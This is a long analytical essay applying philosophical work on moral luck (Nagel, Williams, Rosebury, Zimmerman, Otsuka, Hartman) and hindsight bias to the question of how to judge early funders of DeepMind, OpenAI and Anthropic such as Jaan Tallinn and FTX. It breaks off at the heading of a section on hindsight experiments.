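# Moral Luck and Hindsight Bias in Judging the Early Funders of AI Labs

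## Who paid for the first AI labs, and why they are now judged for it

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence. DeepMind began in London in 2010, OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit, and Anthropic in 2021, after a group of researchers left OpenAI. A handful of donors and investors funded each lab at first, and several of them did so because they feared the technology. They hoped that a careful lab would build it first, or that the researchers would listen to them if they gave money. The labs now race one another. Critics blame the early funders for that, while admirers sometimes credit them with making the race safer than it would otherwise have been. Two ideas bear on who is right. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases in which people correctly judge someone morally for something that depends largely on factors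 outside that person's control. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once a result is known, to think it was more probable or foreseeable than it was.

The Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, shows how difficult it is to judge the early funders. Around 2008 he became convinced that advanced AI could endanger humanity's future, and he later co-founded two organisations that work on such dangers, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. In 2020 he told CNBC that humanity had a one-in-six chance of not surviving the century, according to NDTV Profit. A year later he led Anthropic's first large funding round. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that when Anthropic listed its shares on the stock exchange in November 2026, Forbes put his stake at about $15.6 billion at the issue price. The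 question is whether he did wrong in 2021, and whether anything that happened afterwards, such as the fortune or the AI race, affects the answer.

These questions became pressing in the autumn of 2026. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in *WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal story by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR News. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Anthropic then went public, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* that the listing enriched the seven cofounders, early employees and investors including Amazon and Google. Amazon's gain raises no special puzzle, since it was a large company investing in a promising supplier. It is harder to judge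 the people who paid early and said at the time that they were afraid.

### The early funding decisions

In this report, a funder is either a donor who gives to a lab or an investor who buys shares in it. In a funding round, a company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price, and one of them, the lead, usually settles the terms. Rounds are lettered in order, so a Series B follows a Series A. The holder of a board seat is one of the directors who oversee the company and can replace its chief executive. For example, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board in connection with its Series C. Non-voting shares give their owner a claim on the company's value but no say in shareholder votes.

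| Date | Funder and lab | Amount | Gift or shares | Board seat or vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Peter Thiel, then Jaan Tallinn and others, in DeepMind | Tallinn reached a stake of 1% | Shares | Small minority holding for Tallinn |
| From 2015 | Elon Musk, to OpenAI | Tens of millions of dollars | Gifts | Board seat, which he left in 2018 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, to OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Gift | Board seat for Holden Karnofsky, its head |
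| May 2021 | Tallinn (lead), James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, in Anthropic's Series A | $124 million | Shares | Tallinn led the round |
| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead), Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, in Anthropic's Series B | $580 million | Shares | FTX's shares carried no vote |

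Tallinn invested in DeepMind's Series B and Series C rounds, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. Google bought the company in 2014 for $650 million, which made his 1% stake worth about $6.5 million.

Musk and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, donated to OpenAI and received no ownership stake in return. Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its original non-profit mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a federal court dismissed the suit in May 2026 after a jury trial of several weeks, and that he plans to appeal. Musk may have a grievance as a donor who believes OpenAI broke its word, but whether he also bears some blame for founding and funding it is a separate question, and the lawsuit did not depend on the answer.

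The line between donor and investor is unclear at Anthropic, because sources differ on how Moskovitz invested. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* lists him under his own name among the Series A investors. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reports that he took part through Open Philanthropy. If he did, the shares were bought by a philanthropic body, which people may reasonably expect to answer for its choices in public.

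The second round was nearly five times the size of the first. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) named the participants, and three of them, Bankman-Fried, Ellison and Singh, worked at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX or its sister trading firm. FTX put in $500 million, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). Tallinn put in about $60 million over both rounds. So some 71% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in 2021 and 2022 came from a company whose founder a jury later convicted of fraud, and under 9% came from Tallinn, whose name comes up most often. The attention each funder gets does not match the size of their contribution here, which is a reason to treat both measures with care.

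### The charge and the defence

Race dynamics are the pressure on competing labs to move faster and spend less on safety because rivals may do so. Suppose two labs each have a new model they want to test for another six months. Each would wait if it could count on the other to wait, but neither can, and the lab that releases first gets the customers, the recruits and the next round of funding. Both therefore cut testing short, although both would have preferred to wait. A third lab gives each of them another rival that might release early.

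Critics inside the AI-safety community, the loose network of researchers and donors who work to prevent disasters from AI, argue that the early money started or sped up this race. In their account, distrust of each lab led to the founding of the next. DeepMind's founders took money from people who worried about AI and then sold the company to Google. Musk and Sam Altman distrusted DeepMind under Google and founded OpenAI, which took gifts from safety-minded donors and then Microsoft's investment. Amodei and his colleagues distrusted OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which took money from safety-minded billionaires and then $8 billion from Amazon.

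Anthropic is the critics' main example. It first trained its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back for safety research. A year later it was pitching investors on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would cost a billion dollars over eighteen months, and it went on to release products with abilities that ChatGPT lacked. The critics concede that none of these releases went far beyond the state of the art and that OpenAI has behaved more recklessly, but they do not think OpenAI is the right standard of comparison.

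They also object that the funders lent the labs moral credibility. When someone known for fearing AI publicly backs a lab, engineers who share that fear feel able to work there, career advisers recommend it, and outsiders find it harder to tell whether the lab is reducing the danger or adding to it. On this view, if an openly accelerationist company had done the same work, people worried about safety would at least have known how to regard it.

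But researchers did much of what this charge describes. The people who founded Anthropic built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 while still at OpenAI, before Anthropic had received any funding, and Microsoft's $1 billion paid for much of the computing. The charge applies to a funder only if, without that person's money, the lab would have started later, or smaller, or not at all.

Defenders of the early funders reject that step with the displacement argument, that a cautious funder's money replaces money from someone who cares less about safety. Friends and colleagues of Tallinn told the Wall Street Journal that he sees his stake in Anthropic this way, and he seems to have acted on it. Before investing in 2021, he asked Amodei to look for rival offers from venture capital funds, Ámbito reports, because he wanted to take another investor's place without adding resources that would speed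 up AI. If that worked, his investment changed who owned the shares but left Anthropic no richer than it would otherwise have been.

The displacement argument depends on how many rival investors there were. The journalist Karen Hao, in her history of OpenAI, concluded that even in Silicon Valley, companies and investors did not invest unreservedly in ever-larger models until ChatGPT showed what the money could buy. ChatGPT came out eighteen months after Anthropic's Series A. If she is right, a rival fund willing to invest $124 million in Anthropic in May 2021 may have been hard to find, and the argument is weaker for that round than for any investment after 2022.

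The funders' defence also rests on their hopes, and the record supports this part better. When Anthropic sought their money, it called itself an AI safety and research company, and it said that it would spend the Series A on research towards systems that people can steer and interpret (Anthropic, 2021). Its founders had left OpenAI over concerns about safety. People familiar with the deal told CNBC that Tallinn did not expect a profit. Amodei has argued for a "race to the top", in which a lab that competes well and behaves well pushes its rivals to match it. Something like this happened in 2023, when Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above set levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published policies of their own. Critics call these policies thin and voluntary, and point out that Anthropic later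 revised away one of its original commitments, but these later failings do not show that the funders' hope was foolish in 2021.

The two parts of the defence don't fit together well. If another investor would have paid the same sum, Tallinn's money did not speed anything up, but it did not make Anthropic possible either, so he can take no credit for any good that a careful lab has done. He can then point only to the difference he makes as a shareholder. He told the Estonian newspaper Äripäev that he invests in AI firms to be present and talk to people, but it is unclear how much anyone with a holding of about 1% can change by talking. He also plans to spend his returns on non-profits that support AI safety. Those returns grow with Anthropic's commercial success, which is what the critics object to. Tallinn has acknowledged some of this, telling the Wall Street Journal that a safety-focused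 company is a great thing to have and is also "proliferation". The AI-safety community remains split over whether to join and fund the labs or to support only independent research.

### Judging before the result and after it

Much of this quarrel comes from whether people judge the decision ex ante, by what was known when it was made, or ex post, with knowledge of the result. Judged ex ante, the Series A was a bet on a new company with a research plan and no product, but judged ex post, it was early funding for one of the most valuable companies in the world and a leading competitor in the AI race.

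The ex ante standard may be harsher on Tallinn than judgment by outcomes, even though it seems more lenient. A venture fund that had never considered catastrophic risk could plead ignorance in 2021, though that is a poor excuse. Tallinn had been warning of the danger for more than a decade, so surprise is a weaker excuse for him. He can argue that he weighed the danger and thought his money would reduce it, and anyone can check that reasoning against the evidence available in 2021.

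Whether or not the ex post standard is fair, it is hard to apply because results keep changing. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, well above the issue price of $83. By 24 November they had traded below $83, though the 2021 funding decision had not changed. The larger result, the effect of advanced AI on the world, is even less settled, so an ex post verdict given now is based only on the results so far.

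People who argue about the funders also tend to be judging different things. Some may be judging whether the decision to pay was reasonable, on those terms and given the evidence at the time. Others may be judging the person's motives, honesty and care. Some are judging the result, and a race can be a disaster even if nobody who helped to start it deserves blame. Others want to know what the funder owes now, which could be an explanation, a share of the gains, or an effort to repair the damage.

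Judgments of a funder's character, decisions, results and obligations can differ. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, roughly $800 million more than FTX had paid. That was good for FTX's creditors, but it does not excuse Bankman-Fried for investing while he was misusing his customers' deposits. Two people may agree that Tallinn is honest and well-meaning and that his 2021 investment was a mistake, yet disagree about whether his $15.6 billion puts him under any obligation.

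Judging the result of a funder's decision requires knowing that result, and judging what the funder owes now should also take it into account, since nobody can repair damage without looking at it. But knowing the result distorts judgments of the decision itself, because people who know how the story went find it hard to imagine not knowing. Praise has the same problem, and anyone who declines to blame one funder for an unlucky result should not praise another for a lucky one.

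The first question is whether results should count at all, because a reader who thinks that luck never changes what people deserve can leave the race and the fortune out of any verdict on the person. A judge looking back from 2026 then has to correct for hindsight before asking what was foreseeable, meaning what a reasonable person in the funder's position would have taken into account given the evidence then available. Next, the judge needs to estimate the money's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without this funder's money. After that, the judge can consider DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic one at a time, and then ask what their funders owe now.

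## Deciding whether the result should count: the argument over moral luck

Most people would agree in the abstract that it is unfair to blame someone for bad luck. Philosophers call a stricter version of this idea the Control Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines it as the rule that we may assess people morally only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. As a corollary, we ought not to assess two people differently if they differ only because of factors beyond their control.

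Small cases support the principle. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her. Suppose two drivers obey every rule of the road, and one of them kills a dog that runs in front of his car. He will feel worse than the other driver, but few people would blame him more.

Other everyday judgments conflict with the Control Principle. Suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes fail in both cars, but a child is standing in the path of only one. People blame the driver who kills the child far more. Or suppose two people shoot at their victims with the same plan and resolve, but one victim trips just as the bullet arrives. Only one shooter is a murderer, and many legal systems punish murder more severely than attempted murder. Yet neither driver controlled where the child stood, and neither shooter controlled whether the victim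 tripped, so either these judgments are wrong or the Control Principle is false.

The same can happen with funders. Two investors might read the same papers, ask the same questions and put the same sum into two similar labs. One lab never grows beyond a small research group, while the other becomes a leader in a race that its founders had promised to calm. A critic who condemns only the second investor violates the corollary, unless the critic can point to a difference between the investors other than how their labs fared.

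The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the puzzle much of its modern form. His *Moral Luck* (1979) names four kinds of luck that affect what we judge people for. Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, such as whether a careless driver happens to hit a child. Circumstantial luck is luck in the choices a person faces. Someone who shared all of Tallinn's fears in 2021 but had no fortune never had to decide whether to fund a lab. Constitutive luck is luck in one's temperament and abilities. Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that lead a person to act as they do, which is the old problem of free will. Critics and admirers of the funders both point to what the labs became, so their dispute mostly concerns resultant luck. The other kinds matter here only where an argument about results depends on them.

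Nagel does not think we can escape the puzzle by rejecting the Control Principle. We may drop a rough generalisation once counterexamples pile up, but whenever someone points out a new way in which a person lacked control, we feel the force of the excuse again. He compares the problem to scepticism about knowledge, where our ordinary standards for checking a belief seem to leave nobody knowing anything if we apply them without exception. Two centuries earlier, in a passage Nagel quotes, Adam Smith wrote that we all accept the rule in the abstract, but that in particular cases the actual consequences still change how we feel about what someone did.

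### Gambles: the revolutionary and the painter

The driver with bad brakes and the man with the gun are poor models for a funder's decision, because both have done something wrong before luck affects the outcome. An investor who backs a lab in the hope of making AI safer may have done nothing wrong. Nagel treats such choices separately, as decisions under uncertainty.

Nagel's main examples are political. In 1825 a group of Russian officers, the Decembrists, persuaded their troops to revolt against the tsar. If they had won and set up a constitutional government, Nagel writes, they would be heroes. They lost, and they bore some responsibility for their soldiers' terrible punishments. If the American Revolution had been a bloody failure that brought harsher repression, he argues, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but they would also have had to blame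 themselves for what they helped to bring on their compatriots. His third example is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the Munich agreement of 1938. If Hitler had then died of a heart attack, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but Munich would not be the moral disaster that made his name notorious.

Nagel argues that in each case we can make one assessment of the choice in advance, but another must wait for the outcome, because the outcome determines what the person has done. He denies that a careful enough decision puts someone beyond reproach however things turn out.

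Nagel argues that knowing the ending changes more than how we feel, because we can state the verdict beforehand, as a conditional. A parent who has left a baby in the bath with the tap running knows, while still on the stairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have only been careless if it has not. A revolutionary likewise knows before the first shot that failure will make him responsible for useless suffering. An investor in May 2021 could have said that funding the lab would do good if it taught its rivals caution, and harm if it only gave them one more rival to outrun. But Nagel also holds that some acts are so bad in themselves, or so risky, that no result can make them right. Anyone who thinks that building advanced AI is such an act can condemn the funders without waiting for the outcome.

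Nagel describes how we judge people by results and why this troubles us, but he does not recommend the practice. He concedes that it looks absurd if people are responsible only for what they control, and he compares it to strict liability, the legal rule that holds someone liable for harm without proof of fault. He thinks the problem has no satisfactory solution.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* recounts that Nagel wrote his essay as a commentary on one by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams coined the phrase "moral luck" and expected it to sound like a contradiction. His essay, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, centers on a painter called Gauguin, though Williams does not claim to follow the historical facts. This Gauguin leaves his family to live a life in which he can become a great painter, knowing that they have a real claim on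 him and caring about it. He cannot know whether he has the gift. Williams holds that only success can justify the choice. Gauguin will have a basis for thinking he was justified if he succeeds, but not if he fails.

Williams considers whether some rule could have justified Gauguin before he left. A rule that great artists may neglect their families is useless to him because he does not know whether he is a great artist. A rule for people who are convinced of their greatness would reward self-delusion. Williams thinks a rule for people who are reasonably convinced is no better, and asks whether Gauguin is supposed to consult professors of art. So any justification has to come afterwards. It is also limited, because even if Gauguin succeeds, he gains no right to his family's agreement, and they may go on reproaching him.

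Williams also distinguishes two kinds of failure. If Gauguin is injured on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again, he has given up his family for nothing, but the injury does not prove him wrong about himself. Williams calls this failure extrinsic because the bad luck comes from outside the project. If Gauguin reaches Tahiti, paints for years and turns out to have no great talent, the failure is intrinsic, and it proves wrong the hope he acted on. Lang (2018) argues in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that extrinsic failure leaves Gauguin without a justification, whereas intrinsic failure makes him unjustified.

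A funder's position is closer to that of Anna Karenina, Williams's other example, who leaves her husband and son for her lover Vronsky. Her project fails because the relationship cannot withstand the demands that she and society place on it, so the cause of failure lies partly in Vronsky. If he had died in an accident, their life together would have ended without proving her hopes wrong. A donor or investor who hopes that a careful lab will set an example also depends on other people, mainly the founders. If a fire or a hostile government had closed Anthropic in its first year, the bet would have gone untested. But if the founders gave up their caution under commercial pressure, or rivals copied the products and ignored the safety policies, the funder would have been wrong about what the money was meant to achieve.

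*Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams*, a later paper, rejects the reading of Williams on which such a failure is simply bad luck for the funder. It argues that a failure that comes from inside a project is not just unlucky, and that only luck from outside can cancel responsibility. On that view, an investor whose founders turn out to be careless cannot blame bad luck, because choosing them was part of the project.

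Nagel asks how much blame a person deserves, while Williams asks whether success can partly shield someone from ordinary moral criticism. Lang thinks the later debate owes more to Nagel. Lang also considers six interpretations of what might justify Gauguin, Williams's example, and disputes all of them. Williams later conceded that his essay had encouraged misunderstandings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his later position as a split between morality, which by its nature excludes luck, and ethics, the wider question of how to live. So someone who cites Gauguin to prove that a bad result makes a funder more blameworthy is claiming more than Williams did in the end. The example supports the narrower claim that a person may be unable to say whether a gamble was worth taking until the outcome is known.

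### The case for judging only the decision

Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, replies to both Nagel and Williams that we should judge an intentional act by what the person knew and reasonably believed when acting. This standard is demanding because, besides having good intentions, the person must find things out, ask how far self-interest may be biasing the answer, and allow for being wrong. The graver the stakes, the more the person must inquire. They may stop when further questions would probably do less good than acting, and too much questioning can itself become a fault.

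For the early funders, that duty was nearly as strong as it could be, because few stakes are higher than the one-in-six danger to humanity that Tallinn had described. Rosebury lists vested interests among the things that can distort judgment, so an investor holding shares had more to guard against than a donor did, even if he expected no profit.

Rosebury answers Williams by considering what Gauguin would have had to ask himself. Gauguin assumes that he cannot become a great painter at home, that his family will be happier if he stays, and that art lovers will gain if he goes. The first assumption is highly speculative, and he ought to test it before leaving. Professors of art cannot tell him whether he will succeed, but he asks them so that he cannot justly be accused of taking too little trouble over a grave decision. If he does his honest best and still fails, Rosebury considers the failure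 practical rather than moral, because morality does not require infallible foresight. If he succeeds, he may congratulate himself as a gambler does.

A funder in 2021 had the same kind of assumptions to test: that the founders could not build a careful lab without this money, that the lab would stay careful once it had competitors, and that its rivals would copy its caution and not just its products. Nobody could have known for certain then whether these were true, but a judge can still ask whether the funder questioned them, whom the funder consulted, and how the funder responded to unwelcome answers.

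Rosebury and Nagel also differ over appeasement. Nagel thinks Hitler's survival helped make Munich the disaster it became. Rosebury illustrates a failure of inquiry with a politician "in the grip of wishful thinking" who appeases an insatiable aggressor. If that description fits Chamberlain, much of what looks like his bad luck was his own poor judgment about Hitler. Likewise, when a lab disappoints, what looks like its funder's bad luck may be a result the funder would have predicted by looking harder.

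Rosebury thinks that a parent who leaves a baby alone in the bath is equally negligent whether or not the baby drowns, and that the parent who finds the child alive has good reason to break into a cold sweat. The parent whose child has died feels horror and self-reproach, which blend and strengthen each other. People can correct for this emotional effect when they stop to judge. Williams uses "agent-regret" for the special distress of someone who has caused harm, and a person can feel it fully while deserving no blame.

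Rosebury answers the objection that the law punishes results by arguing that legislators have several aims. Punishing every reckless decision as if it had ended in disaster would require the state to watch people's private deliberations. Punishing murder more than attempted murder gives a half-hearted attacker a reason to stop short of killing. Neither consideration concerns what the offender deserves, so we can't infer moral desert directly from the penal code.

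Michael Zimmerman has a different explanation for why results seem to matter, which separates the scope of responsibility from its degree. Scope is what a person is responsible for, and degree is how much blame or praise the person deserves. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, illustrates this with two drunk drivers who mount the kerb in the same way. Killer hits a pedestrian, while Merely Reckless hits nobody because nobody is there. Zimmerman holds that Killer is responsible for more, since she is responsible for a death, but that the two are equally blameworthy. Hartman cites David Enoch and Andrei Marmor as treating such cases similarly.

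This distinction lets a critic describe the results of a funder's investment accurately without adding blame for them. An investor whose lab sped up the race may have that to answer for, while an equally careful investor whose lab folded does not.

The philosopher Matt Talbert's argument supports the same separation and bears on funding rounds with many participants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of a shooting by two assassins. In one, either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation differ on which version gives each assassin the larger share in the death. Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle that dispute before deciding how blameworthy the assassins are, and he concludes that causal contribution, and therefore the outcome, doesn't affect the degree of blame. If he is right, we can judge how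 well or badly Tallinn decided without knowing whether another investor would have replaced his money. Tallinn's belief about replacement in 2021 still matters, because it was part of the decision.

Enoch has since added a comparison with practical reasoning. A basketball coach must choose who takes the last shot in a tied game. If she picks the player with the best chance and he misses, no sensible person would call her choice irrational. Enoch argues that if we can assess rationality apart from results, we can assess morality that way too, and that we have reason to, because how well someone acted in their circumstances predicts their future conduct better than one outcome does. Williams would not have accepted the premise, since he thought Gauguin's success could affect even whether his choice was rational. The coach is also an easy case, because she knows roughly how often each player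 scores, while funders in 2021 had no record of earlier AI races to consult.

### How much a bad result reveals

Defenders of the Control Principle still have to explain why judging by results comes so naturally. Norvin Richards, Rosebury and Judith Jarvis Thomson, among others, give the epistemic argument. They argue that we can rarely see how careful a person was, so we use the result as evidence. Careless people cause harm more often than careful ones, so when harm occurs it is reasonable to suspect carelessness. The result changes what we have reason to believe about the person, but not what the person deserves.

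To illustrate how strongly a bad result suggests carelessness, suppose that half of 2,000 funders are careless, and that careless funders get bad results 60% of the time and careful ones 20% of the time. Then 600 careless funders and 200 careful ones get bad results, so a judge who knows only that a funder got a bad result should raise the probability of carelessness from 50% to 75%. Good results go to 400 careless funders and 800 careful ones, so a good result should lower the probability to about 33%. People who know only the result therefore reason soundly when they think worse of a funder after a bad one, although a quarter of the funders they suspect were careful.

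Now suppose the judge finds a dated record, written before the result, of what the funder thought might go wrong, whom the funder asked, and why the funder went ahead. Say 800 of the 1,000 careful funders leave a convincing record of thorough inquiry, but only 20 of the careless ones do. Assume also that leaving a record does not affect how the bet turns out.

| What the judge knows | Careless funders who fit | Careful funders who fit | Chance that the funder was careless |
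|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this funder | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| A bad result | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| A good result | 400 | 800 | 33% |
| A convincing dated record | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| A convincing dated record and a bad result | 12 | 160 | 7% |

The bad result still triples the odds of carelessness, but the record has made those odds so small that tripling them changes little. The result moved the judge by 25 percentage points when there was no record, and by fewer than five when there was one. If the record settled the question of care outright, the result would not move the judge at all. This is why documents from the time matter more to a verdict on the funders than the state of the race in 2026 does. Documents can also count against a funder. If they prove that a funder never thought about competition between labs, a good result does not make that funder careful.

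The 60% and 20% probably overstate how strongly a bad result points to carelessness. They suit a driver, whose care strongly affects whether anyone dies. The course of the AI race depends on rival labs, chip supplies, governments and the thousands of people who built the systems, and a careful shareholder with a small stake cannot do much about most of that. If careless funders saw bad results 60% of the time and careful ones 55%, a bad result would raise the chance of carelessness only from 50% to about 52%.

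Records have weaknesses too. A funder may write a memo to impress a board or leave out an embarrassing doubt, and few investors write much down. Statements made before the result are better evidence than statements made after it. Tallinn gave his one-in-six estimate before he invested in Anthropic, so it is good evidence of what he feared at the time. A message from 2021 would strengthen the story that he asked Amodei to find rival offers first, since both men now have reasons to remember the deal favourably.

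Believers in moral luck stress that the epistemic argument has a limit. Nagel stipulates that the lucky and unlucky drivers are equally reckless, so the death is no further evidence about either of them. If people still put more blame on the driver who killed someone, suspicion of hidden carelessness cannot be their whole reason. Rosebury would reply that people struggle to accept such stipulations, because nobody in real life is ever that certain about another person's mind. Experiments on ordinary judgments give him some support, since people who compare the two cases tend to blame the drivers equally.

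### The case for letting the result count

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, starts from the reactions that Rosebury wants to correct. People resent those who succeed in doing harm more than those who fail, and they feel more guilt when they have done harm themselves. When they face a decision, they feel that its consequences bear on its moral quality. Moore's simple explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also thinks his opponents concede too much when they accept that someone who has killed ought to feel worse. If greater self-blame is appropriate, he sees no good reason to deny that the person deserves more blame.

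Opponents can answer that Moore has left out rival explanations. Resentment may come from suspicion that the person was careless, from grief, or from the fact that the person has more things to answer for. Agent-regret also differs from self-blame, because a person can feel terrible about a death and want to make amends while correctly believing that it was nobody's fault. Moore needs his explanation to work better than all of these combined, and the cases of the drivers and gunmen do not show that it does.

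His second argument is about what control means. When people say that a result was a matter of luck, he suggests, they usually mean that it was freakish, far from the normal course of events. A gunman who hits his target in calm weather does not control the wind, but he controls what he does in the ordinary sense, and nobody would call his success a fluke. Believers in the Control Principle can accept freakishness as an extra excuse without giving up the principle. Moore's distinction still helps in judging funders. A lab that grows large and then competes is doing what companies with investors normally do, so an investor could not plausibly call that freakish. The size of Tallinn's eventual fortune is easier to call freakish, since few people in 2021 would have predicted it.

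Michael Otsuka proposes replacing the Control Principle with the view that a person is blameworthy only if they had enough control to be entirely blameless. Someone who had that control and did wrong anyway has accepted a risk, so any harm that follows may increase their blame, even though chance determined whether it occurred. Otsuka borrows a distinction from Ronald Dworkin's work on equality. Option luck is how a gamble turns out when a person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how a risk turns out when nobody gambled, as when a dog runs under the wheels of a careful driver. Otsuka holds that option luck can affect the degree of blame, but brute luck cannot create any.

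This fits investment well, because a funder can always decline an offer of shares and loses only money by doing so. The best reply is that Otsuka's argument supports a difference in the scope of blame (what someone is to blame for) but not in its degree (how much they are to blame). A reckless driver who kills a dog must answer for its death, and the owner will understandably be angrier than one whose dog got away. But whether the extra anger is justified is the point in dispute, so Otsuka cannot use it as evidence.

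Hartman raises a different objection. Many philosophers reject resultant moral luck because they think it would be unfair for the presence of a pedestrian to decide how much blame a driver deserves, and he asks them to apply fairness consistently. He adds three more people to Killer and Merely Reckless, and the differences among all five are due to luck. No Start gets drunk and climbs into her car, but the engine fails. Works Tonight would have gone to the party and driven home drunk, but her employer called her in. Scarred Childhood never drives drunk because a drunk driver killed her father, but she would have done so without that history.

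Hartman argues that if fairness rules out blaming Killer more than Merely Reckless, it also rules out blaming Merely Reckless more than Works Tonight or Scarred Childhood. Anyone who follows this reasoning through must hold that people can be responsible for something only if they created themselves out of nothing, which nobody has done. So a defender of fairness must either give up moral responsibility or accept that morality is unfair, in which case unfairness is no objection to resultant moral luck. Moore argues more bluntly that "luck is luck", and whoever lets it matter anywhere must let it matter everywhere. Hartman does not rely on that premise, because he thinks kinds of luck may differ in morally relevant ways, so his conclusion is weaker than Moore's. He removes one reason for denying resultant moral luck but does not claim that this argument proves it exists.

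Zimmerman accepts much of Hartman's demand for consistency but draws the opposite conclusion. He holds that Works Tonight, though not responsible for anything in particular, is just as blameworthy as Merely Reckless, because she would have done the same thing if her employer had not called. By this reasoning, a billionaire who would have bought Anthropic shares without asking any questions, if anyone had offered them, would deserve as much blame as one who did. Many people find that hard to believe. The philosopher Nathan Hanna describes Jenny, who grows up in a peaceful utopia but would collaborate with a tyranny if she ever encountered one, and he denies that she is as culpable as an actual collaborator.

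Others look for a principled position between the two extremes. Eduardo Rivera-López suggests that we should accept moral luck only where we could not hold anyone responsible without it. On his view, we cannot avoid judging people for choices that their circumstances put before them, but we can hold them responsible without counting results. Hartman objects that Rivera-López assumes what he needs to prove. In an earlier book, Hartman compared three people who set out to commit murder. A sneeze stops the first from pulling the trigger, a bird intercepts the second's bullet, and the third kills his victim. Hartman takes the first to be less blameworthy than the second, and infers by analogy that the second is less blameworthy than the third. Critics reply that the first two seem equally blameworthy, in which case the analogy gives no reason to blame the killer more.

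Rosebury has another way to avoid Hartman's dilemma, because his case does not rest on fairness. He rejects resultant moral luck on the ground that we judge a person's intentional act in light of what that person knew, which does not include how the act turned out. Circumstances and upbringing can shape the act itself, so he can consistently judge people influenced by them while disregarding results. This seems to be the most secure position for someone who wants to keep ordinary responsibility and give no weight to outcomes, though it does not resolve deeper puzzles about free will.

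### Whether a bad result can create a fault

The two camps may be closer over the funders than this suggests. Many of those who let results count begin with someone who has already done wrong, and hold that a bad result makes the wrong worse. Nagel says that in cases of negligence and failed attempts, culpability seems to be the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. If so, a funder with no fault has no culpability, however bad the race becomes. He also says that a truck driver who kills a child will feel terrible but will not have to reproach himself unless he was negligent, even in a minor way such as missing a brake check.

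On Otsuka's account, brute luck cannot make anyone blameworthy. Moore's gunmen and Hartman's drunk drivers are all wrongdoers before luck divides them, so those cases might show that a result can make a fault worse, but not that it can create one. In notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, an ethics lecturer asks students why we accept that bad luck might make someone morally worse, but not that it can turn an innocent action into a bad one. Otsuka's answer is that people can be blamed only if they could have avoided blame, and if a result could create fault by itself, no amount of care would ensure that they avoided it.

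Nagel disagrees about decisions under uncertainty. There, he writes, the outcome seems able to turn the overall verdict from positive to negative, which multiplication cannot explain. His imaginary American founders make a noble attempt, lose, and have to blame themselves. Williams's Gauguin can do everything reflection requires and still turn out unjustified if he has no talent. An investor who gambled on a careful lab is closer to these people than to a drunk driver, so a defender of the funders needs more than the truck driver example.

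But the American case is less clear than Nagel makes it. The founders' duty to blame themselves could mean that they deserve blame for a choice that was reasonable when they made it, that they are responsible for many deaths, which Zimmerman would grant without adding any blame, or that they would feel agent-regret. Nagel needs the first meaning, but it fits poorly with calling the attempt noble. Rosebury would add that the founders, if they were serious people, would never be sure that they had looked hard enough at the risk of defeat. An outsider with good evidence that they had could reasonably tell them to stop blaming themselves.

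Even if Nagel is right, a judge still has to start with what could have been foreseen. His verdict on the revolutionary follows from a conditional judgment that someone could have made before the fighting started, which is impossible for an outcome nobody could imagine. If no reasonable inquiry in 2021 would have revealed the harm, Otsuka, Rosebury and Zimmerman will not blame the investor for it, and Nagel's own argument gives little ground for doing so. If the harm was foreseeable and the investor never looked into it, all four find fault and disagree only about whether the harm makes it worse. The dispute over moral luck decides the verdict when the investor saw the risk, weighed it as well as anyone could and invested, and the harm happened anyway. Nagel may condemn that investor, but Rosebury will not.

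The same order applies to praise. If Anthropic eventually made the race safer, a venture fund that bought shares only for the return, without considering safety, would have helped cause something good, but most people would hesitate to call it admirable for that. A funder who was careful and public-spirited deserves credit for the decision whether or not it works.

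## Correcting for hindsight: what the experiments show

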